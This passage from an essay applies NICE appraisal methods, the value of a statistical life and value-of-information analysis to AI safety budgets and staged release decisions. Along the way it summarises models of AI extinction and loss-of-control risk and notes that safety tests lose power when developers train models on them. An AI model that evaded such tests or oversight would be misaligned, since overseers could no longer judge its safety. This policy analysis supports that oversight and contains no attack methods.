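The present range of £25,000 to £35,000 comes from a trade deal that the British and American governments announced on 1 December 2025. The text of the deal, published by the Office of the US Trade Representative as *Arrangement on Pharmaceutical Pricing* (2026), commits Britain to paying 25% more for new medicines from April 2026 and lists the higher threshold as one way to do this. Britain also promised to raise its spending on new medicines from 0.3% of GDP in 2026 to 0.6% by 2036. In return, the United States agreed not to put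 tariffs on British medicines before 20 January 2029, provided the major British drug companies keep to their own pricing agreements with the US government.

In March 2026, ministers gave themselves the power to set the threshold, and NICE's committees began using the new range in April. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) calls the threshold "a matter of public policy" that reflects how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments. OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* agrees that elected ministers should arguably decide this, since the public may also want to support research and economic growth, but questions whether any evidence supported the new numbers. Ahmed, a health minister, told Parliament in *Drugs* (2026) that the government would not publish its impact assessment because it contained commercially sensitive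 information.

NICE still asks its committees to consider the care that a new treatment displaces, "albeit at a higher value", as NICE put it before the change. This mixes the two meanings. A minister can decide that the NHS will pay more for a QALY from a new drug, but that doesn't change how many QALYs other patients lose.

The higher range may also raise prices more than it widens access. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year, in addition to the current total of about 70. For those 70, a higher threshold mainly allows companies to charge more. A drug that adds 0.5 QALY could justify an extra cost of £15,000 at the top of the old range and £17,500 at the top of the new one, although patients get the same benefit.

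Cross, Claxton and Hill, in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, estimate that the whole deal will cost the NHS in England £44.7 billion by the end of 2036, and that displacing other care will lead to about 229,000 extra deaths. They assume that Britain meets its spending targets and that the NHS gets no extra money to do so. In November 2026, the ABPI estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Patients who get a new medicine are much easier to count than those whose scan or operation comes too late. In September, the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, to examine whether the deal is good value (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look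 at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*).

### Pricing risk without a fixed budget

AI safety as a whole has no fixed budget. Developers, governments and foundations each decide how much to spend, and a company that buys a better filter may pay for it out of profits or higher prices instead of cutting other safety work. Without a shared budget, nobody can estimate what other safety work an extra pound of spending would displace. The foundation has a fixed £10 million, but to set a threshold based on displacement, it would have to know how much risk its money could remove elsewhere, which nobody has measured. For now, an appraiser who wants a price for lower risk has to ask what people would be willing to pay for it.

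The usual measure is the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for $10 million.

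Economists estimate how much people value a reduction in their risk of death from surveys and from behaviour, such as how much people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets, or how much more they earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

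If the life of someone with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, roughly five times the top of NICE's range. An AI safeguard priced this way could therefore pass at a cost per year of life that NICE would reject for a drug. The difference comes mostly from what the threshold means, so it isn't evidence that AI safety is a better buy than medicine.

### Jones's model

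In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the value of a statistical life to estimate how much a whole country should spend on AI safety. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts put the risk from advanced AI at least as high, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount to give up.

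He starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger comes within the next 10 to 20 years, this could justify spending 5% to 10% of income each year, provided the money would remove the risk.

The full model has one typical person who divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of several years, and it is lower if people have spent more. Spending should rise until another dollar would do as much good as consumption as it would by improving the chance of survival. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, this gives:

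s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would cut the risk by at least a hundredth of 1%. He puts the risk at 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years compared with what they consume in one year. With $10 million per life and average consumption of $56,000, it is about 180. The right-hand side is then:

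0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

By this rough reckoning, at least 1.8% of GDP should go to reducing the risk. But effectiveness isn't really a constant, because the first dollars remove more risk than later ones. Jones therefore assumes that some of the risk is beyond anyone's reach, and that each extra dollar removes a little less of the rest than the last one did. He chose the following inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
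|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of remaining life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Weight on future generations | none | none |

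The value of life has the best evidence behind it, from decades of studies of wages and safety. Jones adjusts it downwards because people will have fewer years left to lose by the time the danger comes. The risk estimate comes from expert opinion. Nobody has any data on the two shares that describe what spending can achieve, so he tries almost every possible value for them.

With the baseline inputs, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. The next table shows how the result changes when one input changes at a time:

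| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
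| Future people count as much as everyone alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These shares depend on the ranges, so they aren't the probability that AI safety is worth paying for. When Jones allowed the starting risk to go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs where the best amount was zero fell to 12.8%.

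### When the best amount is nothing

A country should spend nothing if even the first dollar would be worth more as consumption. In Jones's model, this is approximately the case when:

effectiveness of a year's GDP × number of years × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay here is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, it is about 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. This is well above 1, so spending is worthwhile. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the left side would fall to 0.6. If the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would fall to 0.3. Both values are below 1, so the best amount to spend in either case is zero. Most of the runs with no spending combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

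The March 2025 version of the paper also seems to undercount costs. Jones appears to count ten years of spending when he works out how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when he works out the cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP. By Jones's own figures, removing all the removable risk is worth only about 60% of a year's GDP, and this spending removes just two-thirds of that risk. Counting the cost of all ten years would divide the left side of the test by ten, from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount to spend in the baseline would be zero. The rough figure of 1.8% would fall to about 0.2% a year.

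If this is right, very large spending is justified only if the risk is higher than 1% or the spending is more effective than assumed. Many experts do think the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. With a starting risk of 5% and all ten years' costs counted, the model gives about 8% of GDP a year. The method can still be used after the correction, but its answer ranges from zero to more than most countries' defence budgets, depending on inputs that nobody has measured.

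### What the discussant objected to

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper at a meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research in July 2025. He called it "admirably bold" and praised its transparency, but questioned most of its parts. Jones does not appear to have published a reply.

In his slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari doubts the comparison with Covid-19 because Covid-19 caused identifiable deaths and had well-defined countermeasures, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He suggests climate change as another comparison. Its dangers are more concrete than AI's and its trends more predictable, yet the United States spends only about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on it. Jones's figures are therefore far from current practice,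 although the United States may be spending too little on the climate.

Lashkari also questions the estimates of risk. Experts' answers depend on how a question is framed, and critics of the survey Jones cites say its questions and funding reflected a prior concern with extinction. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, in which people who don't trust any single probability choose the action that does best under the worst plausible one. Doubts about the estimates could therefore justify spending more than Jones recommends.

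For a practical appraisal, his most damaging objection is that safety spending is hard to separate from decisions about AI itself. Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer, but most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how fast AI develops or who may use it. At the time, all American investment in AI was about 1% of GDP, so a safety programme of 15.8% of GDP would have been many times larger. The model also leaves out the progress people would give up, which would probably be much of the real cost.

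The model also omits catastrophes that leave people alive, such as a permanent concentration of power, and does not account for what people learn about the danger as AI develops. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, which affects whether the value of a statistical life still applies at that scale.

Safety spending could also make matters worse. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) points out that many people who work on the risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. In Jones's model, spending can be wasted but can't do harm. An appraiser who thought some safety research also speeds up dangerous AI would need to allow for a negative effect.

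Jones estimates the value of reducing risk as a whole and doesn't rank particular safety measures. The spending in his model could go to filters, outside testers or research on deception. A government that accepted the 8.1% figure would know roughly how large a budget to set, but not what to spend it on.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley do price a list of measures, although AI is only a small part of it. They address longtermists, people who are especially concerned with how well humanity's long-term future goes. Some longtermists argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because of all the people who would never be born. Shulman and Thornley reply that a government that acted on this argument would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny cuts in risk, and voters would vote it out. They argue that the cost-benefit analysis US agencies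 already use for road safety and pollution justifies much more spending, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

Their list covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as at least five billion deaths, by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then takes four steps:

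1. In a world of nine billion people, a catastrophe that kills five billion would kill each American with a probability of 5/9. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
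4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, and that alone would exceed the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions cautious. They think the programme would more likely cut the risk by 0.5 points, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

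The choice of threshold matters here as much as it does for NICE. In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley repeat the calculation with $100,000 per QALY, and the last two rows of the table extend it to lower values:

| Price of the benefit | Value of a 0.1-point cut in risk | Worth $400 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life | $646 billion | Yes |
| $100,000 per QALY | $412 billion | Just |
| $50,000 per QALY | $206 billion | No |
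| £13,000 (about $17,000) per QALY, as in estimates of what the NHS displaces | $70 billion | No |

With a cut of 0.5 points, every row except the last would pass. So the claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis suffices holds if the threshold is based on willingness to pay, but is much less secure if the money comes out of a health budget. Shulman and Thornley also warn against counting trillions of future people as beneficiaries and then comparing the result with a threshold meant for benefits to people alive now, because almost anything would pass.

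The 0.1 points is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. No study supports this judgement about plausibility. It also differs greatly from Jones's baseline, in which the first 0.1 points would cost about a third of a year's American GDP, or roughly $9 trillion, more than 20 times the cost of the programme.

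AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the programme, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. At $646 billion for 0.1 points, the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 points, or 1 chance in 65,000. At the same rate, the foundation's £10 million, about $13 million, would need to lower the risk by only 1 chance in 50 million. Both of its proposals might well meet this low threshold, but so might many bad proposals. A price based on willingness to pay can support an argument for a larger budget, but the foundation would still have to compare its two proposals with each other.

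### Release decisions when AI also saves lives

A regulator deciding whether to release a system also has to weigh its benefits. Jones had examined this trade-off in an earlier paper, in which AI makes people richer but might kill them all. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long society should go on using such a technology. As Lashkari sets out the model, people should stop at the point where:

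value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Using AI is then worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times yearly consumption. A year of life is now worth about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption, so people should start using AI. As they get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption, and they should stop when the ratio reaches ten.

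How long people would choose to use AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to them. Economists often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Under that assumption, people would use AI for 40 years, become about 55 times as rich, and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. Another standard assumption is that the benefit of extra consumption approaches a ceiling. People would then stop after four and a half years, having become about 1.6 times as rich and taken a risk of about 4%. It is difficult to test which assumption is better over that range because nobody has experienced being 55 times as rich.

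The acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also helps people live longer. Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) that if AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from 4% to 25% or more. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra possessions do. Someone with 40 years left who could have 80 would break even on expected years of life at a 50% risk of immediate death. The people in Jones's model discount the future and want to do better than break even, but the same logic applies. Neither this model nor his later one gives any weight to future generations, who would lose everything if the gamble failed.

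A regulator could easily misuse the 25%, because it comes from a choice between having such an AI and never having it. Regulators more often choose between release now and release after another six months of testing. About 60 million people die each year. If the AI would halve that number, 15 million more people would die during a six-month delay, or about 0.2% of the world's population. If all lives count equally, the delay would be worthwhile if the testing lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points, even if the total risk were far below 25%.

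## Deciding when the evidence is weak

A regulator considering six months of extra testing would need to know how much the testing would lower the chance of extinction, and nobody has measured that. HTA committees also have to decide while important numbers are missing, and they have several tools for this. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis measures how uncertain a result is. Value of information analysis estimates the expected gain from learning more before deciding. Managed access lets patients have a treatment while researchers are still collecting the evidence.

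### Running the model thousands of times

In a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, the analyst gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, some more likely than others, and runs the model thousands of times with values drawn at random. NICE asks for the average result and for the share of runs in which the treatment is cost-effective at £25,000 and at £35,000 per QALY.

The average benefit and the share of runs in which a measure pays for itself can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a monitor costs $10 million a year. In 90% of the runs it prevents losses of $2 million, and in the other 10% it prevents losses of $200 million. The monitor pays for itself in only one run in ten, but on average it prevents $21.8 million of losses, more than twice its cost. Measures against rare accidents will often follow this pattern, so a committee that considered only the share of runs would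 reject many that are worth having.

The average of many runs can also differ from a single run with average inputs. Suppose half of attacks come from amateurs, who get past the safeguards 10% of the time and then do $10 million of damage, and half come from professionals, who succeed 30% of the time and do $90 million. The expected loss per attack is $1 million for amateurs and $27 million for professionals, or $14 million on average. Multiplying the average success rate (20%) by the average damage ($50 million) gives only $10 million. NICE therefore asks analysts to allow for inputs that rise and fall together.

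A simulation's results depend heavily on the ranges given to its inputs, as they do in Jones's simulations of safety spending. NICE wants these ranges to represent the available evidence, but there is little evidence on most AI safety measures. A simulation could still show which inputs affect the results most.

Wider ranges also cannot correct a model with the wrong structure. NICE asks for separate analyses under each plausible structure, sometimes with a probability attached to each. An appraiser of the cyberattack filter could run one model where blocked attackers give up and another where they switch to an open-weight model. The filter prevents far fewer attacks in the second model, so averaging the two results would hide how much the filter's value depends on whether attackers switch, which is the main thing the company needs to find out.

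### Whether to test before release

NICE defines decision uncertainty as the probability that the decision would change if the true cost-effectiveness were known. It also tells committees to consider the consequences of a mistake. Value of information combines the probability of a mistake with its consequences, as an invented example shows.

A regulator has to decide whether to release an AI system. There is an 80% chance that its safeguards will hold, in which case release brings a gain of 10, and a 20% chance that they will fail, in which case it brings a loss of 30. The units could be billions of dollars. Holding the system back is worth 0. If a perfect test could first reveal whether the safeguards will hold, the regulator would release the system only if they did:

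release now = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

test first, then decide = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

value of perfect information = 8 − 2 = 6

If delaying the release for the test reduces its value by 3, testing first is still worth 5, compared with 2 for immediate release. The regulator should accept any delay that reduces the value by less than 6, which is the 20% chance that immediate release is a mistake multiplied by the loss of 30.

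A test is worth most when releasing the system and refusing it are equally good options. This happens when the chance of failure is 25%, and a perfect test is then worth 7.5. If the chance of failure were 1%, the regulator would release the system without a test, so a perfect test would be worth only 0.3. If the chance were 90%, the regulator would refuse without a test, and a perfect test would be worth 1.

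The next table changes one assumption at a time. "Test first" leaves out the cost of the delay.

| Situation | Release now | Test first | Value of the test | Worth a delay costing 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 2 | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| Test catches 90% of failing safeguards and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones | 2 | 6.6 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Test catches 60% of failing safeguards and wrongly fails 20% of sound ones | 2 | 4 | 2 | No |
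| Perfect test, but the regulator could stop a failure after a loss of 5 | 7 | 8 | 1 | No |
| Perfect test, but a rival's release means a failure here adds a loss of only 5 | 7 | 8 | 1 | No |

An imperfect test leads the regulator to hold back some good releases and allow some bad ones. If the test wrongly fails 10% of sound safeguards, it has to catch at least 63% of unsound ones to justify the delay. Developers rarely know what share a test catches, and that share can fall if they train a model on cases like those in the test, as Anthropic found.

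The fourth row shows why it matters whether a loss can be reversed. If the regulator can withdraw the system after a small loss, it can learn from the release itself, and a long delay isn't worthwhile. If the whole loss of 30 follows before anyone can act, the regulator has to learn about the risk before release. A regulator that holds a system back can usually release it later, although people may never recover the benefits they missed in the meantime.

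In the last row, a rival is about to release a system with the same flaw. If the safeguards fail, attackers will cause a loss of 30 through the rival's system whatever the regulator decides, and a second flawed system will add 5. Immediate release is worth 7 to the regulator, compared with 5 for testing first. But if a single rule covered both companies, the regulator should compare their combined totals, which are 16 − 0.2 × 35 = 9 if both release now and 16 − 6 = 10 if both test first. A regulator that can't control the rival should therefore allow immediate release, even though the total would be higher if both companies tested first.

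### A risk ceiling and a deadline

A delay may also give researchers time to improve the safeguards. The value of that time depends on how productive safety research is, which is the central unknown in the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). The model covers the period from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. During that period, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. In this model, a catastrophe means that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

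The regulator promises to keep to a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling limits the risk of catastrophe in any month to roughly 5% for three leading companies combined. Under the deadline, no stage of development may come more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a foreign rival could otherwise catch up. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, the monthly risk passes the ceiling in month 13, and the total risk of catastrophe is 75%.

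The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research reduces the danger fast enough. Without any safety research, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. In Gan's main scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if the company puts all its computing power into safety, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as in that scenario, 30 months would be too short, and no policy could keep both promises.

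Gan's solution is for the company to learn first, by spending up to a year using all its computing power for safety research. It then develops its models along the same path it would have followed at full speed. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, it can follow that path with an eighth of the total instead of half, and put the rest into safety research or customer services.

How much the policy costs customers depends on what the regulator knows about productivity. If the regulator can only be sure that productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value (Gan's term for productivity in the main scenario), it has to choose a cautious version of the policy. If it knows that productivity is at least the fitted value, it can choose a cheaper version.

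| | Full speed | Cautious version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest productivity at which both promises hold | none | 69% of the fitted value | the fitted value |
| Months of learning first | 0 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Customer services lost over five years | 0% | 13% | 4.1% |
| Customer services lost over two years | 0% | 100% | about 52% |
| Risk of catastrophe at that lowest productivity | not applicable | 8% | 8% |
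| Risk of catastrophe at the fitted value | 75% | 2% | 8% |

The gap between 13% and 4.1% can be read as a value of information. Evidence that productivity is at least the fitted value would save customers about 9% of five years' services, and the regulator could still keep both promises. Before paying for a study, the regulator would have to allow for the chance of a different finding. If the study had an even chance of establishing the fitted value and would otherwise change nothing, it would be worth about 4.5% of five years' services.

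But part of that saving comes from accepting more risk. If productivity really is at the fitted value, the cautious version leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe and the less cautious one leaves 8%. A regulator that switched after seeing the evidence would keep its promises but accept a risk six percentage points higher. Gan reports risk and services separately and doesn't put a price on either, so the model can't be used to judge whether the exchange is a good one. The ceiling alone guarantees little, because risk held at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to 77%.

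The inputs are forecasters' judgements, mainly from the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and policy proposals for advanced AI. The group estimated that strict government oversight would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan derived the fitted value from this estimate by treating the oversight as a 12-month pause, so "known to be at the fitted value" means known to match a guess. Others think the starting risk is much lower, but Gan finds that a lower starting risk doesn't change the productivity the policy needs, provided the ceiling falls in proportion.

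Other assumptions matter more. If the period lasted 36 months instead of 18, customers would lose 43% of five years' services under the cautious version and 6.1% under the cheaper one, so better information would save four times as much. If half of what researchers learned from early models didn't apply to later ones, the cautious version would need productivity 7% above the fitted value. And if safety research achieved nothing, one of the rules Gan tests, which limits computing power for capability research, would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points because slower development would leave people using dangerous models for longer.

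### The Cancer Drugs Fund

Sometimes the only way to get better evidence is to use the technology. The Cancer Drugs Fund is England's largest experiment with this. According to *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?*, the government set it up in 2010 to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had not, or had not yet, recommended as cost-effective. Its spending rose from £200 million in 2011–12 to over £400 million in 2014–15. After a reform in 2016, NICE took over the funding decisions, and the Fund began to provide managed access.

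NICE can now send a promising drug to the Cancer Drugs Fund if the evidence is too uncertain for a normal recommendation. Patients get the drug for a limited time while the company and the NHS collect more data, and then NICE reappraises it. Paul, Wakefield and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability* that the most common problem with the evidence is that too few patients in the trials have died to show how much the drug extends life.

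Most drugs pass the second appraisal. Afsardeir, in *Bridging the Uncertainty*, counted 24 reappraisals between February 2022 and March 2025. Of these, 23 ended in a recommendation, including five for a narrower group of patients. The median time from entering the Fund to routine funding was 43.6 months, and the process often took longer than planned. Only five of the 24 reappraisals ended with no substantial uncertainty. Lumanity (2022), a consultancy working for the ABPI, found a lower success rate of 78% in an earlier set of exits from the Fund.

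A high pass rate could mean that NICE chooses drugs well, that companies lower their prices at the end, or that committees are reluctant to take a drug away. Afsardeir found that companies claimed similar QALY gains at entry and exit, which suggests that their first predictions were reasonable, though both sets of estimates are the companies' own. If 23 of 24 drugs would have passed anyway, the extra data had little value except where they narrowed the group of patients or lowered the price. The Fund's main benefit may then have been earlier treatment.

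The ABPI argues that committees may have relied too much on the Fund to put off decisions. It also notes that most of the new evidence came from further follow-up of clinical trials. The ABPI represents the drug industry, which would prefer earlier approval, but its point about evidence is important because information that would have arrived anyway is not a benefit of managed access.

NICE can also seek a lower price instead of collecting data. If a drug is cheap enough to be cost-effective even on pessimistic assumptions, the committee can recommend it without resolving the uncertainty. Entries to the Fund have fallen since 2017–2019, which Paul and colleagues link to more flexible pricing deals. An AI developer could do something similar by limiting what a system can do, so that the loss would be small even if its safeguards failed.

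### Taking a drug away

NICE does sometimes refuse a drug after its period in the Fund. The immunotherapy Keytruda was available this way for a type of urinary tract cancer, but its long-term benefit remained uncertain even with the new data. Pharmafile reports that NICE closed it to new patients but let existing patients continue. NICE also recommended against further use of Tecartus, a therapy that re-engineers patients' own immune cells, because it worked less well in practice than in trials. Three charities formally challenged that decision, according to The Independent, saying that patients had very limited alternatives.

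Drug companies also resist losing funding. HSJ's *Cancer drugs spared funding axe following appeals* describes three drugs that NHS England had planned to remove from the Cancer Drugs Fund but kept, at least temporarily, after the companies appealed.

Farmer, Barnish and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of managed access agreements in England based on stakeholder experience*, heard more about these pressures in focus groups with 57 people who had worked on such schemes, including officials, doctors, and representatives of patients and companies. Committee chairs said the prospect of withdrawing a treatment did not bias them, but they knew that a refusal could take it away from patients and force hospitals to reorganise. Other participants worried that companies would exploit this to hold out for a higher price. Some also thought managed access had been used to avoid refusing treatments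 even when more data were unlikely to help.

The rules make it easier to refuse a drug by protecting patients who already take it. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, these patients may continue treatment until they and their doctor decide to stop. Farmer and colleagues note that the company has to pay for this. Companies dislike the arrangement, particularly for lifelong conditions, but it means the NHS does not have to choose between paying for a poor drug and withdrawing it from patients who depend on it.

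### Staged release with a way to stop

For medical AI that changes often, Hill and colleagues recommend a version of managed access in which access depends on collecting evidence, monitoring the system and setting explicit criteria for stopping. The same approach could suit other AI systems. For example, a regulator could let vetted organisations use a new model first and widen access only if the evidence is good.

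| Cancer Drugs Fund | Staged release of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Patients who meet set conditions | A limited number of vetted organisations |
| An uncertainty that the committee has named | A specific question, such as how often the safeguards fail |
| Data from trials and NHS records | Usage records and attempts by outside testers to break the safeguards |
| A new appraisal after a set period | Access that ends on a set date unless the regulator renews it |
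| Company pays for existing patients after a refusal | Developer pays to move customers to another system |

The system in the earlier example can show how much depends on the ability to stop. Suppose the regulator releases it to 500 organisations for six months. If the safeguards hold, the gain is 8 instead of 10 because everyone else has to wait. If they fail, the regulator notices and stops the release after a loss of 4:

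staged release = 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 4 = 5.6

Staged release is better than releasing the system to everyone now, which is worth 2, and slightly better than a perfect test with a delay costing 3, which is worth 5. But this assumes the regulator would withdraw a failing system. If there were only an even chance of that, and the full loss of 30 followed otherwise, staged release would be worth 3. For staged release to beat testing first, the regulator would have to be at least 88% likely to withdraw a failing system. The Cancer Drugs Fund's experience suggests that withdrawal would be difficult once hundreds of organisations relied on the system.

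Setting the stop criteria before release would help. Farmer and colleagues recommend agreeing on the terms of exit at the start, before anyone depends on the treatment. For an AI system, the terms could be that access ends after one confirmed attack on an outside organisation, or if testers get past the safeguards in more than 1 in 1,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below that, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. The permission should cover a named version, so that an update can't replace the system under study unnoticed.

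The regulator would also need evidence from people who have nothing to lose by reporting problems. Participants in the focus groups worried that patients might exaggerate a drug's benefits and play down its side effects if their access to it depended on the results. An organisation that relies on an AI system has a similar reason not to report the system's failures, and the developer has a stronger one.

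A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can cut off access at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, though not after publishing the weights. In this respect, an AI system is easier to stop than a drug. But the compromise that protects cancer patients, letting them continue with a disappointing drug, often wouldn't work for AI. An organisation that keeps using a model that helps attackers puts other people at risk, whereas a patient who stays on the drug takes most of the risk. The regulator would usually have to withdraw such a model from everyone, including customers who had used it responsibly.

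A small first stage may also miss rare failures. If the safeguards fail once in a million uses and the first stage covers 100,000 uses, the chance of seeing no failures is about 90%. At 10 billion uses a year, the same safeguards would fail about 10,000 times a year.

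## How NICE valued antibiotics as insurance, then switched to scoring

Some safeguards matter mainly in a disaster that may never happen, so no trial period is likely to show their value. In 2022, NICE tried to price such protection when it appraised two antibiotics, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam, for infections that resist most other drugs. Part of their appeal was insurance value, the worth of being prepared for a rare disaster, beyond the benefit in ordinary years. NICE's committee produced a figure for each drug but based much of it on judgement, and two years later NICE replaced the calculation with a points system.

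### Why a reserve antibiotic is hard to value

The more people use an antibiotic, the faster bacteria become resistant to it. Doctors therefore keep the best new antibiotics for patients whom nothing else will help. This keeps the drugs effective for longer but leaves their makers with few sales before the patents expire. According to NICE's *Cefiderocol for treating severe drug-resistant gram-negative bacterial infections* (2022), companies had only 41 new antimicrobials in clinical trials in 2020, compared with about 1,800 drugs that use the immune system against cancer.

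The NHS decided to test paying a fixed annual fee for an antibiotic, regardless of how much hospitals used. To help set the fee, NICE needed an estimate of the drug's total benefit to England instead of a cost per QALY for the average patient. The academics who built the model set the drug's price to zero and estimated its net health benefit for the whole population over 20 years. They converted any change in hospital costs into health at £20,000 per QALY, then the bottom of NICE's range.

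Two of the three randomised trials included only patients whose infections still responded to carbapenems, a standard group of strong antibiotics. The third included very few patients with the kind of resistance in the model. With so little direct evidence, the academics relied on a surrogate outcome, whether the drug stopped bacteria growing in a laboratory. For part of the model, they asked five to seven experts how laboratory results related to deaths and time in hospital.

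The drug's value in the model also rose with the number of patients who received it, although a reserve antibiotic stays effective only if doctors seldom use it. A committee member raised this problem at workshops described in NICE, NHS England and DHSC's *Lessons learnt from the UK project to test new models*.

Like antibiotics, tests of AI behaviour become less useful over time, in their case because developers train their models on them. A company might therefore keep its best test in reserve until just before a major release. An appraiser who valued tests by how often the company ran them would give that test the least credit, even though it is the most worth protecting.

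### Five kinds of wider value

An antibiotic can help people who never take it. The committee considered five kinds of wider value that researchers had proposed for antibiotics:

| Kind of value | Where the benefit comes from | The committee's view of cefiderocol |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | A drug that kills few kinds of bacteria replaces one that kills many, which slows resistance | None, because cefiderocol itself kills many kinds |
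| Transmission | Treated patients infect fewer people | Unlikely, but uncertain |
| Enablement | Transplants, chemotherapy and other risky procedures can go ahead | Important, and only partly in the model |
| Diversity | Doctors rely less on each existing drug, so resistance to it develops more slowly | Real, and missing from the model |
| Insurance | The drug is ready if existing ones stop working | Real, and only partly in the model |

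Transmission value could be negative. A drug reduces the spread of bacteria if it shortens hospital stays, but it may increase the spread if it keeps very ill patients alive for longer. Enablement value was hard to model because nobody had evidence on how having the drug would change doctors' decisions to operate.

Enablement may be the most useful of these ideas for AI. For example, the broad biology filter on Claude Fable 5 let Anthropic avoid a delay, so its benefit included everything other users did with the model during the time the delay would have lasted. An appraisal that counted only the attacks prevented would have left out this benefit.

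### From 5,400 QALYs to 16,200

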